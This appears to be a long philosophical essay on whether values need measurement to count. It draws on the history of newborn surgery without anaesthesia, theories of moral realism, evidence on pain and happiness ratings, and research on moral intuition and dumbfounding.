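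Scientists need judgement too. In *Polanyi's Overcoming of the Dichotomy of Fact and Value*, Allen traces the demand for exact, impersonal and fully explicit knowledge to the success of physics. Polanyi replied that physicists themselves depend on values they mostly apply without stating. They have to judge which problems are interesting and which lines of enquiry look promising, or they would only pile up data.

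### Surgery on newborns

Into the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. One common operation on premature babies closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report from the 1980s that 77% of newborns who had this operation received only a muscle relaxant, either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Practice varied. In a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991), the assistant director of a newborn unit in Long Beach called it "totally baseless" to claim that almost all premature babies had gone without anaesthetic until a few years before.

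*Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988) reviewed the beliefs behind the practice. Early researchers had pricked newborns with pins and seen them move their whole bodies rather than purposefully pull the limb away. They inferred that the higher parts of the brain were not involved and that the baby did not perceive pain. Other doctors pointed out that newborns' nerves lack much of their myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals. Some thought that babies could not experience pain as adults do because they might not remember it, or that they had evolved a high pain threshold to protect them during birth.

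These were poor reasons. Adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin, and a baby's slower signals have a shorter distance to travel. Forgetting an operation does not show that it did not hurt.

Doctors also worried, more reasonably, that the drugs might kill the babies. Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988) attribute the widespread use of nitrous oxide and muscle relaxants alone to concern about the side effects of stronger anaesthetics, in *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*. According to *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, many clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that newborns felt nothing. The two explanations are compatible, since a doctor who doubts that a baby feels pain will accept very little risk to prevent it.

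Premature babies could do little to correct the mistake. Anand said in a Los Angeles Times story (1987) that they may be too weak to cry or flinch, and that tubes in their throats may silence them. During surgery, the muscle relaxant stopped them from moving, so they would have looked equally still to a surgeon whether or not they were in pain. *The fetal pain paradox*, a paper on the related and still contested question of pain before birth, reports that clinicians dismissed even the signs that were visible during bedside procedures, because neurological studies had supposedly shown that newborns could not feel pain.

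Some doctors and nurses worried about babies' pain before they had a way to measure it. National Geographic reports that intensive care nurses approached the Canadian researcher Celeste Johnston in the early 1980s because they wanted a way to measure babies' pain, which suggests that they already believed in it. In 1981 two doctors, Robinson and Gregory, published a paper showing that premature babies could safely be given fentanyl, a strong opioid, during surgery. Anand and Hickey note that the paper justified using the drug by citing "philosophic objections", not physiological evidence that the babies needed it.

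Anand supplied physiological evidence in his Oxford thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn* (1985), which compared blood samples taken from 29 newborns before and after surgery. Their hormones and metabolism changed more than adults' do, though for a shorter time. He then ran three randomised trials.

The best known is *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), by Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, published in the Lancet. The trial included 16 premature babies who needed the ductus operation. All received nitrous oxide and a curare drug. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, at 10 micrograms per kilogram. The other eight received only the first two drugs, which was roughly what most such babies were given at the time.

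The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger surges of adrenaline and other stress hormones, and larger rises in blood sugar and lactate. Their urine contained significantly more of a marker of muscle breakdown on the second and third days after surgery. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications that the fentanyl group did not, and Yuki and colleagues report that these babies needed more help with breathing. The trial had only eight babies in each group, too few to show whether fentanyl saved lives, and the researchers wrote only that it "may be associated with an improved postoperative outcome".

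Other trials gave similar results. Among 36 newborns having operations other than heart surgery, those given the anaesthetic halothane had smaller hormonal responses and fewer complications, such as irregular heartbeats and stomach bleeding. Yuki and colleagues also describe a comparison of newborns having heart surgery, in which fewer died after deep anaesthesia than after light.

Practice changed partly because of this research and partly because Jill Lawson made public what had happened to her premature son Jeffrey, who died after a ductus operation. She read his medical records and found that he had received a drug that paralysed him but no anaesthetic. According to AVMA's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001), a doctor had assured her that he would be given an anaesthetic. The Washington Post published her account in 1987, and other parents then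 came forward. In *To know where we came from*, Andersen (2020) considers personal stories like hers as important to the change as the research.

In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) recommended general anaesthesia wherever possible when operating on babies, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies*. By 1996, paediatric anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland unanimously agreed in a survey that newborns feel pain. Up to 13% had thought otherwise in a survey seven years earlier, according to *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*. Doctors now routinely anaesthetise newborns for surgery, although the drugs carry risks and animal studies have since found that they can damage immature brains. Smaller procedures remain a problem, and the AAP's *Prevention and Management of Procedural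 Pain in the Neonate* (2016) notes that newborns often undergo painful procedures and that the most premature undergo the most.

The doctors who denied that newborns felt pain wrongly concluded this because newborns could not report it. But the case does not clearly refute the sceptic, since a careful verificationist would say that newborn pain was always observable and the doctors ignored the observations. Measurement also helped to correct the error. The trials gave doctors who feared the drugs a reason to use them, which the nurses' conviction alone had apparently not given them.

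The trials, however, measured stress and recovery, not pain. An unconscious body can release stress hormones too, and Anand and Hickey state that none of their data show whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do. They still concluded that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to newborns, based on several kinds of evidence, including the anatomy of the nerves and the babies' cries and facial expressions. In one randomised study, 90% of circumcised newborns behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16% of uncircumcised ones. A similar study found no such change when the babies had a local anaesthetic. This was good evidence of pain, but it did not measure how much pain the babies felt.

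The doctors were also lucky that anaesthesia was good for the babies' health. If fentanyl had made the babies sicker, someone would have had to weigh the pain against the danger, and they could not have learned from the hormone levels how much the pain counted.

### What values would have to be

Philosophers disagree about whether any values are real, but none of the main positions in that debate requires a value to be measurable in order to count. They therefore don't support a sceptic who concedes the earlier points but still feels that a value without a measure is not quite real.

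Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, a newborn's pain was bad in 1950, even though many doctors then doubted that newborns felt pain, just as mountains had heights before anyone surveyed them. Some realists identify goodness with a natural property such as pleasure, which they may hope to measure, but on their view pleasure would count even if nobody ever managed to measure it. Critics ask how anyone could detect moral facts. Polanyi, as Allen presents him, thought that some descriptions already contain standards, since a heart that pumps too little blood is a failing heart. This is true, but a standard for how well something works is not enough to establish a moral standard, since a thumbscrew can also work well or badly.

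Sensibility theorists compare values to colours. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), John McDowell argued that nobody can understand what it is for something to be red without reference to how red things look to people, yet a tomato really is red, even in a dark cupboard. Similarly, nobody can understand cruelty or kindness without reference to human responses. But a valuable thing merits a response, rather than merely causing one. Harmless spiders, for example, cause fear in many people but do not merit it. Judging whether the frightened man's distress merits a nurse's concern takes some moral sensitivity, and people who make that judgement can give reasons for it and can be wrong. It is not clear how they should settle a dispute about who is sensitive enough to judge, but measurement would not settle it.

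Expressivists follow Ayer in holding that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts, but most of them think these attitudes are open to criticism. R. M. Hare, for example, held that anyone who makes a moral judgement must apply it to every relevantly similar case, including those in which he would be the victim. Allen objects that this leaves nothing wrong with murder in itself. Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, would answer that to call murder wrong in itself is to condemn it even where people approve of it, and that expressivists can do this as firmly as anyone. Expressivism is also compatible with valuing goods that nobody can measure. An expressivist can care about a patient's grief, for example, without having a scale for it.

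Error theorists agree with realists that people who make moral judgements are claiming to state objective facts, but they think there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie defended this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). If he was right, neither the nurse's company nor the number of visits has objective moral weight. Mackie still thought that people had to invent a morality that served their purposes, and they can include concern for the comfort of the dying in it.

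### Claims that nobody could check

The sceptic still has good reason to distrust claims exempt from every check, because people can use them to justify anything. Robbins recalled a story about an Indian official who tried to explain to a Brahmin, a member of the highest caste, that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with this, but he could not see how to prove the Brahmin wrong. If people may claim more of a nurse's time by appealing to an invisible good, someone could claim everything by appealing to an invisible superiority. People have made similar appeals to disgust they could not explain.

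The remedy is to ask how a claim can be checked, which need not involve a number. Some claims that sound uncheckable can be checked. The Brahmin and the untouchable have similar bodies and brains, they cry out at similar injuries, and the Brahmin would presumably reject the same boast from someone who ranked above him. These facts don't measure their happiness, but they leave his claim to a factor of ten without support.

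The hospice manager can ask the same of the nurse who wants two hours with the frightened man. She does not have to put a number on what he will gain, but she should be able to say what would change her mind. She might reconsider if he was no calmer when she stayed, or if a colleague who knew him well thought he wanted to be alone. If she says that nothing would change her mind, the manager has no good reason to take her away from the other three.

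## How well can feelings be measured?

A good can matter morally even if no one can measure it, but the hospice manager would still have less to guess about if she knew how much each staffing plan would reduce each patient's distress. People have been trying to measure such feelings for more than two centuries.

### Adding up moments

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, held that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In 1789 he listed what to consider when estimating that balance, including how intense each pleasure or pain would be, how long it would last, how likely it was and how many people would feel it. He did not say how to measure intensity and did not expect anyone to go through the whole list before every decision.

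In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. He also imagined an instrument, the hedonimeter, that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve. Its height would show the intensity at each moment, and the area under it the total. Edgeworth assumed that every just-noticeable increase is worth the same, whoever feels it, and accepted that he could not prove this.

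The psychologist Daniel Kahneman returned to the idea in the 1990s. Economists generally use "utility" to mean what people's choices show they want. Kahneman called this decision utility and contrasted it with experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. To measure the experienced utility of an episode, researchers ask a person to rate the feeling at regular intervals, multiply each rating by the time it covers, and add up the results.

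The sum is meaningful only under assumptions that Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin set out in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Each rating has to include everything that affects how the moment feels, such as dread of what is coming next. Zero has to mean neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so that a neutral minute adds nothing. A minute at a given level has to count the same whether it comes early or late. One minute at 8 also has to be exactly as bad as two minutes at 4, which requires a ratio scale. If people would rather have ten minutes at 4 than one minute at 8, the ratings need converting before anyone adds them.

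Suppose these assumptions hold, and two patients rate their pain once a minute during a procedure.

| | Shorter procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4, 2 |
| Total | 15 | 21 |
| Average of worst and last | 8 | 5 |

The second patient has the same experience as the first, then two more minutes of pain, so her total pain is greater. But Kahneman and his colleagues found that people tend to judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. This peak-end rule predicts that the second patient will remember her procedure as the milder one.

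### Cold water and colonoscopies

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had students hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still painful but less so. When they had to pick one trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one.

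The Canadian physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients in 1996. Patients' memories of the total pain of a procedure correlated strongly with the pain at its worst point and in its last three minutes. Patients who had long procedures did not remember them as particularly bad.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. When the camera had gone in as far as it would go, staff opened a sealed envelope to learn whether to finish in the usual way or to leave the tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients rated their pain every minute and did not know which group they were in.

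| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Average duration (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending reduced the pain patients remembered by about a tenth, but the trial does not show that people who suffered more in total remembered less pain. Average pain multiplied by average duration was about 99 for the usual ending and 97 for the extended one, practically the same. The extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and the patients who had them happened to report slightly less pain earlier on. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people can prefer more pain to less, because each student went through both versions.

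The trial also does not show that people judge by the peak and end rather than by the average. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with pain at the end. A 2022 review by Balca Alaybek and colleagues, which pooled many studies, likewise found that the peak and end together predicted later judgements about as well as the average did. The evidence that people neglect duration is firmer. In the trial, the length of the procedure had a correlation of only 0.10 with remembered discomfort. Most patients had taken sedatives, which can impair memory, but length mattered just as little to those who had taken none.

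### Pain felt and pain remembered

Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes Kahneman as saying, "Confusing experience with the memory of it is a compelling cognitive illusion." If he is right, a doctor who wants to know how bad a procedure was should look at the total pain patients felt during it, not at what they say afterwards. The argument from pain supports him, since forgetting a pain does not change how bad it was.

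On this view, leaving the camera in for three more minutes does the patient a small harm. At an intensity of 1.7, it adds about 5 to a total of nearly 100. The harm might still be worth it. A bad memory is unpleasant in itself, and a patient who remembers the procedure less badly may come back for one that finds a cancer early. But the evidence that more patients come back after the longer procedure is weak. The difference between 48% and 53% could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for patients' medical history, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the longer procedure raised the odds of returning by 41%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 96%.

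A patient is the authority on her own life, so the doctor should accept her view that the longer procedure was better if she has compared the two and decided that a gentle ending was worth two more minutes of pain. But the peak-end rule describes people who have barely taken the length into account. The doctor can respect her authority by explaining the choice beforehand and letting her make it.

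The objection is stronger for experiences that people care about as a whole. A couple may value a difficult year that ended in reconciliation more than an easy one that ended in a quarrel, even if the moments in each add up to the same total, without being mistaken about how either year felt. Kahneman later gave up the view that well-being is the sum of moments. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he argued that an account of well-being cannot ignore either what people want for their lives or how they feel while living them.

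The total should therefore count most when we judge how bad a short medical pain was, and the memory is useful mainly for predicting what the patient will do next. The frightened man in the hospice has very little time left to remember this afternoon, so how he feels during it matters most. CMS surveys his relatives, whose memories will last much longer, and their answers may depend heavily on his worst and last hours.

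### What people do after giving a rating

Minute-by-minute ratings take too much work for most purposes. Governments and employers usually ask a single question, such as "How satisfied are you with your job?", and record the answer as a number. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) call these numbers "made-up" because satisfaction has no unit, but show that the numbers predict what people do.

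Kaiser and Oswald used surveys that questioned the same people every year in Germany, Britain and Australia, with about 700,000 observations. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. Kaiser and Oswald used each rating to predict whether, by the following year, the person had moved house, separated, changed job or been in hospital. They then made the same predictions without the rating, from a large set of facts, including income, employment, education, marital status, number of children and region. The table gives the share of the variation in each outcome that each method accounted for, with the rating first.

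| Outcome | Germany | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved house | 9.1%, 8.9% | 17.7%, 17.3% | 19.5%, 22.0% |
| Separated | 15.4%, 15.1% | 19.2%, 18.0% | 19.3%, 19.1% |
| Changed job | 10.3%, 9.0% | 4.4%, 2.0% | 20.0%, 18.6% |
| Hospital | 13.5%, 13.2% | 16.2%, 16.5% | 12.7%, 12.9% |

The single rating did about as well as a dozen facts, which is impressive. It did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, usually by very little. Both methods also took account of the person's age, the year and how often that person did such things in general, so the percentages do not show how well the rating works alone.

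The ratings also predicted behavior in a regular way. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive of Their Behavior*, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting, and the chance rose by a fairly similar amount with each point the rating fell. The size of the effect depends on what the comparison accounts for. In Britain, the chance of a hospital visit ranged from about 5% to 25% across the seven ratings of health. When Kaiser and Oswald compared each person only with themselves in other years, and adjusted for changes in income and family, the range narrowed to about 8% to 14%.

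They concluded that people seem to sense a reliable numerical scale for their feelings and can communicate it. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues reply in *Discourse on measurement* (2025) that this conclusion is unwarranted, because a number can predict something without measuring it. The number of Beach Boys records a person has bought probably predicts arthritis, because Beach Boys fans tend to be old, but nobody would call it a measure of health.

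The comparison is a little unfair. A question about job satisfaction is directly about the feeling, and we would expect people who dislike their jobs to quit, so the best explanation of the link is that the answers reflect how people feel. But Pedersen and colleagues are right about the numbers. Kaiser and Oswald observed only how ratings relate to behaviour. A nearly straight line between the two could mean that ratings rise evenly with feelings and quitting falls evenly with them, or that both relationships are curved and the curves cancel out. Such cancelling would be a strange coincidence in four areas of life and three countries, unless the same cause produced it each time. The study therefore gives good evidence that ratings put a person's feelings in roughly the right order, but only modest evidence that the steps between ratings are equal.

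### Stretching the scale

Equal steps between ratings matter whenever researchers compare averages, as the coded comfort ratings showed. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) showed that these comparisons can reverse if the steps are unequal. Suppose the two members of group A both rate their happiness at 2, while the two members of group B rate theirs at 1 and 2.8. Group A has the higher average, 2 against 1.9. Now suppose happiness really corresponds to the square of the rating, so that steps near the top of the scale are larger than they look. The figures become 4 and 4 for group A, and 1 and 7.84 for group B. All four people stay in the same order, but group B now has the higher average, 4.42 against 4.

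The reversal is possible because group B has both the happiest and the unhappiest person. If group A had at least as many people as group B above every point on the scale, stretching the scale could not put group B ahead. Real groups often don't meet this condition, because one of them has more people at both extremes.

Many surveys make things worse by offering only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Researchers then also do not know how much happiness varies among people who give the same answer. A common solution is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang proved that this assumption makes the ranking of two groups' average happiness reliable only if happiness is equally spread out in both, which it almost never is. They re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each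 by stretching the happiness scale in ways they considered plausible. The areas, listed in the empirical results to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, include how happiness changes with age, whether marriage makes people happier and how disability affects happiness.

These results also depend on moral views. Even someone who knew exactly how happy everyone was could care more about relieving misery than about making happy people happier, and so give more weight to differences at the bottom of the scale. That weighting could affect which of the two groups they judged to be doing better.

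Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look at indicators such as suicide, longevity and illness instead. These are easier to verify, but they miss nearly all of the feelings in question. A lonely man who lives to ninety still raises the longevity figure. Another option is to compare medians, because stretching the scale does not change who is in the middle. But the median would not show that several patients in a ward were in agony if the middle patient was comfortable.

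### How people actually use the scale

*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should be asking how close to equal the steps on a happiness scale are, rather than whether they are exactly equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tried to answer that question in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which they updated in June 2026.

They first needed a way to score how uneven a scale's steps are. A score of 0 means that all the steps are equal, and 1 means that a single step accounts for the whole range. Squaring every rating on a scale from 0 to 10 gives a score of about 0.19.

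In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10. Each person then saw a line with randomly placed markers, one for each number, and moved them to show how far apart the numbers had seemed when they answered. Among the 883 who passed checks of attention and understanding, the average unevenness was 0.17. About a third said they had meant the steps to be exactly equal, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5. Another method did not rely on people's accounts of how they used the scale. Participants rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their height, which showed how many centimetres each step covered. The unevenness measured this way was 0.14.

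So most people use the scale somewhat unevenly, and squaring is only slightly more uneven than typical use. The kind of reversal Bond and Lang describe is therefore not far-fetched. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers and found that stretching the scale unevenly could reverse the direction of about 60% of them. Stretching it by a typical amount could reverse about 25%.

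However, 81% of the estimates were for background variables that the papers did not print. A stretch of typical size could reverse hardly any of the statistically significant findings on which the papers based their conclusions. There is also no reason here to single out happiness. In the five leading economics journals, some stretch could reverse 41% of estimates about well-being, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust, and economists have long used the risk and trust scales without much complaint.

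The sizes of effects are much less certain. On average across the studies that covered both, unemployment lowered satisfaction two to five times as much as a 63% cut in household income, depending on which typical stretch one assumed. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put a price on feelings. Ratings may also reliably show the hospice manager that a nurse's company reduces distress, but not whether two hours with one man reduce it more than half an hour each with three other patients.

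### Comparing years and people

People can also change how they use a scale over time. Prati and Senik (2024) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that someone who gives the same rating two years running may feel the same or may be using the scale differently. This could explain the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that Americans had not reported greater happiness as the country grew richer. If people judge their lives by what is normal at the time, a 7 in 2000 may describe a better life than a 7 in 1955.

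In the 2026 version of the paper, Prati and Senik use old surveys that asked Americans to rate both their present and their past lives. If people rate their lives at 7 today and their past lives at 5, but people at the time also said 7, this suggests that the standard for a 7 has risen. When Prati and Senik use such answers to correct the ratings, they find that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. But the correction relies on memory, and people may simply like to think that their lives have improved. In an earlier study, described in the forum discussion *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, Prati and Senik asked Germans to pick the picture that best showed how their satisfaction had changed over the years. Their choices matched the ratings they had given at the time well, which suggests that they had kept to much the same scale and remembered their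 past satisfaction correctly.

Comparing people's feelings raises the problem that worried Robbins. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* separates two requirements: the steps on each person's scale must be equal, and the points must mean the same to everyone. Researchers can test the second by asking everyone to rate something that is identical for all of them. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues did so in 2023 and found substantial differences in how people use scales, some of them related to age, sex and other characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some findings about well-being but not others.

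Such corrections assume that people who give high ratings to other things also give high ratings to their feelings, which nobody can check directly. But they improve on what Robbins had, and so does the finding that people who give low ratings are more likely to leave a job or a partner. That finding would be hard to explain if everyone's scale were wholly private. All this is reasonable evidence that most people who answer 3 feel worse than most people who answer 8, though it doesn't show that one person is exactly twice as happy as another.

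### Mistakes about one's own feelings

All these methods assume that people know how they feel. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that people often make gross mistakes about their current experience, even when they attend to it carefully. For example, many people believe that they see a wide area in front of them clearly. But if they look straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from the side, they cannot tell which card it is until it is almost in front of them. Schwitzgebel thinks we are no better at judging our emotions. He described sincerely denying that he was angry about having to do the dishes, although his wife could see from his face that he was.

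The philosopher Daniel Haybron asked in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007) whether people overlook feelings that last. Someone who lives with a noisy refrigerator may stop noticing it until the motor cuts out and the quiet comes as a relief. Haybron suggested that people can stop noticing low-level anxiety or stress in the same way, so it can spoil their days for years without showing up in a rating.

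Their examples are persuasive, but they cast more doubt on some ratings than on others. Severe pain is hard to overlook, and Schwitzgebel accepts that it is among the most favourable cases for introspection. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out in a large survey, but the mistakes Haybron describes would not, because they all push ratings in the same direction. If most people in a noisy, hurried city have stopped noticing their tension, the city's average rating will be too high however many of them take part.

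People's ratings of their feelings help predict what they do, so the ratings are far from random, but they can still be wrong. A man who overlooks his anxiety may also fail to act on it, and then his behavior would not reveal the mistake. Other people's observations can help. If a patient tells a nurse that he is fine while gripping the bed rail, his grip may be better evidence of how he feels than his answer.

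### What a grief is about

Even a perfectly accurate rating of intensity would not be enough to determine what a patient needs. Two patients might both rate their distress at 7, one because he has just learned that his brother has died, and the other because she is taking a steroid that makes her agitated. Both ratings may be correct, but the woman needs a lower dose, while the man may want somebody to sit with him and hear about his brother. Like the widow on the day of the funeral, he might refuse a drug that would end his distress.

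Ratings suit most bodily pain better than grief, partly because grief is about something and most bodily pain is not. A rating can record how strong and how unpleasant grief is and, if someone repeats the question, how long it lasts, but not who died, what the dead person meant to the mourner or whether the grief is a fitting response to the loss. Those facts affect what other people should do about the grief.

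Researchers can record more than intensity. The McGill Pain Questionnaire, which the psychologist Ronald Melzack published in 1975, has patients choose from 78 words such as "throbbing" and "burning", and their choices can help a doctor tell one kind of pain from another. A hospice could also ask the man what he is grieving for and write it down. His answer would be useful to the nurse, but it couldn't sensibly be added to his rating of 7.

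How much a happiness rating leaves out depends on what makes a life go well. The woman whose sister writes the letters might rate her happiness at 9 and be right about how she feels. A hedonist would say the 9 captures everything that matters to how well her life is going at that moment, while a desire theorist would say it leaves out what she most wanted.

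## Can a judgement nobody can explain be evidence of value?

A rating of 7 does not show whether a grieving man needs company, so somebody has to judge. Suppose the nurse is sure she should spend her two hours with the frightened man, but can say only that it would be wrong to leave him. Her certainty is evidence that he needs her if she is more likely to feel it when a patient needs company than when he doesn't. Suppose nurses like her feel this sure with 80% of the patients who badly need company and 20% of those who don't. If one patient in five badly needs it, her certainty raises the chance that this man does from 20% to 50%, whether or not she can explain it. If she felt equally sure with both kinds of patient, the chance would stay at 20%.

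These figures are invented. Nobody has real figures for judgements of value, because no test can confirm that a nurse was right about what matters. Philosophers who trust such judgements need some other reason to think that the judgements respond to value.

### Reasons that a report cannot pass on

*Beyond Words* (Ebels-Duggan, 2017) compares two students who both believe, correctly, that Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorised a list of great writers, while the other has read the plays and come to see how good they are. The first may well know that Shakespeare is great, but the second has a better kind of reason because he has experienced the value for himself, which Ebels-Duggan calls direct appreciation. A teacher can help him by pointing things out, but her descriptions could not replace reading the plays. If the reasons could be stated in full, an expert teacher would state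 them, and her pupils would only need to listen.

On this account, love works the same way. People come to love someone by knowing him, rarely by accepting an argument that he is lovable. Some philosophers infer that love has no reasons, so that asking a woman why she loves her husband is like asking why she has a headache. Ebels-Duggan replies that love, unlike a headache, includes a conviction that the other person is valuable. If a well-meaning sceptic asked the woman to justify her love, she could mention her husband's kindness, and the sceptic could ask why kindness is enough. She would soon run out of answers, but so would anyone who had to defend the belief that torture is wrong against every question that makes sense.

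The Shakespeare example may not show that the reasons cannot be put into words. "Lear hopes that his dead daughter is still breathing" states one reason why *King Lear* is great, and a pupil who has never seen the play can understand the sentence without feeling its force. Perhaps experience helps people appreciate reasons that others can also state. But stating a reason doesn't pass on that appreciation, so a person may have a good reason that she cannot get across to someone who lacks the experience.

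People can directly appreciate only what they have encountered. Ebels-Duggan believes that every person has incomparable value and that love for a person is therefore always apt, although this does not mean that one should marry every person one loves. The nurse may likewise be right about how much the frightened man matters. But if she has spent less time with the other three patients, her appreciation of him is not evidence that they matter less.

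### Feelings as perceptions

Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring have each defended a perceptual theory of emotion, on which feelings present values much as sight presents colours. Someone who fears a dog experiences it as dangerous, just as she sees its coat as brown. People trust their eyes unless they have reason to doubt them, and on this theory they may trust their feelings in the same way. The theory also explains why a feeling can persist even when it conflicts with a belief. A tourist on a glass floor may be afraid even though she knows it will hold, just as the lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

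*Feeling values* (Hammond, 2019) defends a version of the theory and begins with a classroom observation. Undergraduates who have to justify a moral belief can give reasons for a while, but when they reach a claim such as "suffering for its own sake is bad", they nearly always say that it feels that way, which they almost never say about two plus two being four. Hammond argues that such feelings can be perceptions of the values that make the beliefs true.

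The comparison with sight is weaker than it seems, because we can ask someone to justify being afraid of a man but not to justify why something looks brown to her. Michael Brady argued in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that an emotion is useful mainly because it keeps our attention on something while we look for reasons. That fits the nurse well, since her unease is a good reason to go back into the room and look again. But it also partly supports the perceptual theory, because her unease would be no reason to look again if it had nothing to do with whether something was wrong.

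### What rules leave out

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can codify what a good person knows. However carefully someone wrote the rules of kindness, following them would eventually be plainly unkind in some case. Discussing Aristotle in *From Science to Morality*, Lowney gives the similar example of a soldier who lives by the rule that one should never desert in battle, and then discovers that he is on the wrong side of an unjust war. Adding an exception for unjust wars would not be enough, because someone still has to judge which wars are unjust. McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that even the instruction "add two" works only for learners who share their teacher's sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

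If McDowell is right, a good person who cannot state her principle may have no complete principle to state, and her failure to state one does not count against her. But a bad person may be just as unable to explain his judgements. Lowney treats the person of practical wisdom as the final judge of hard cases, and holds that others may lack this person's insight because their own characters are flawed. A bigot could make the same claim about his critics. McDowell's argument answers an objection to unexplained judgements, but it does not help anyone tell which ones are sound.

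### Putting a good into words

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Sources of the Self* (1989) that people guide their lives by goods they may never have stated, and that stating a good can bring them closer to it and strengthen its influence on them. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, takes "inarticulacy" to be Taylor's central charge against modern moral philosophy, but complains that Taylor explained the idea of articulation far too little.

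The nurse's unease shows how articulation might work. She first tries to explain it as "he's frightened", then as "he's frightened of dying alone". She can tell from the second explanation what to offer him. He can also correct her, which nobody could do while she had only a feeling. He may say, for example, that he is worried about who will look after his wife.

The philosopher Annette Baier was more suspicious of the demand to put intuitions into words. In a passage that Scripter quotes, she observed that conscience often does not come in sentences, and that philosophers make students feel muddled when they cannot fit an intuition under a universal rule. She suggested that the philosophers might be the muddled ones. Her view is closer to Taylor's than it seems, because a universal rule is only one way of putting something into words, and the nurse's second sentence isn't a rule. The nurse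 can be entitled to her judgement before she finds that sentence and still have good reason to look for it, though she may settle for an explanation that merely sounds good.

### People who run out of reasons

Psychologists have studied what happens when an interviewer argues against each reason a person gives. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister, decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another task, the experimenters offered students two dollars to sign a paper selling their souls, with a note at the bottom that it was not a binding contract.

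At first 20% of the students said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others said they just knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Jonathan Haidt later used such responses to argue that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that students did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for there being no bad consequences for anyone.

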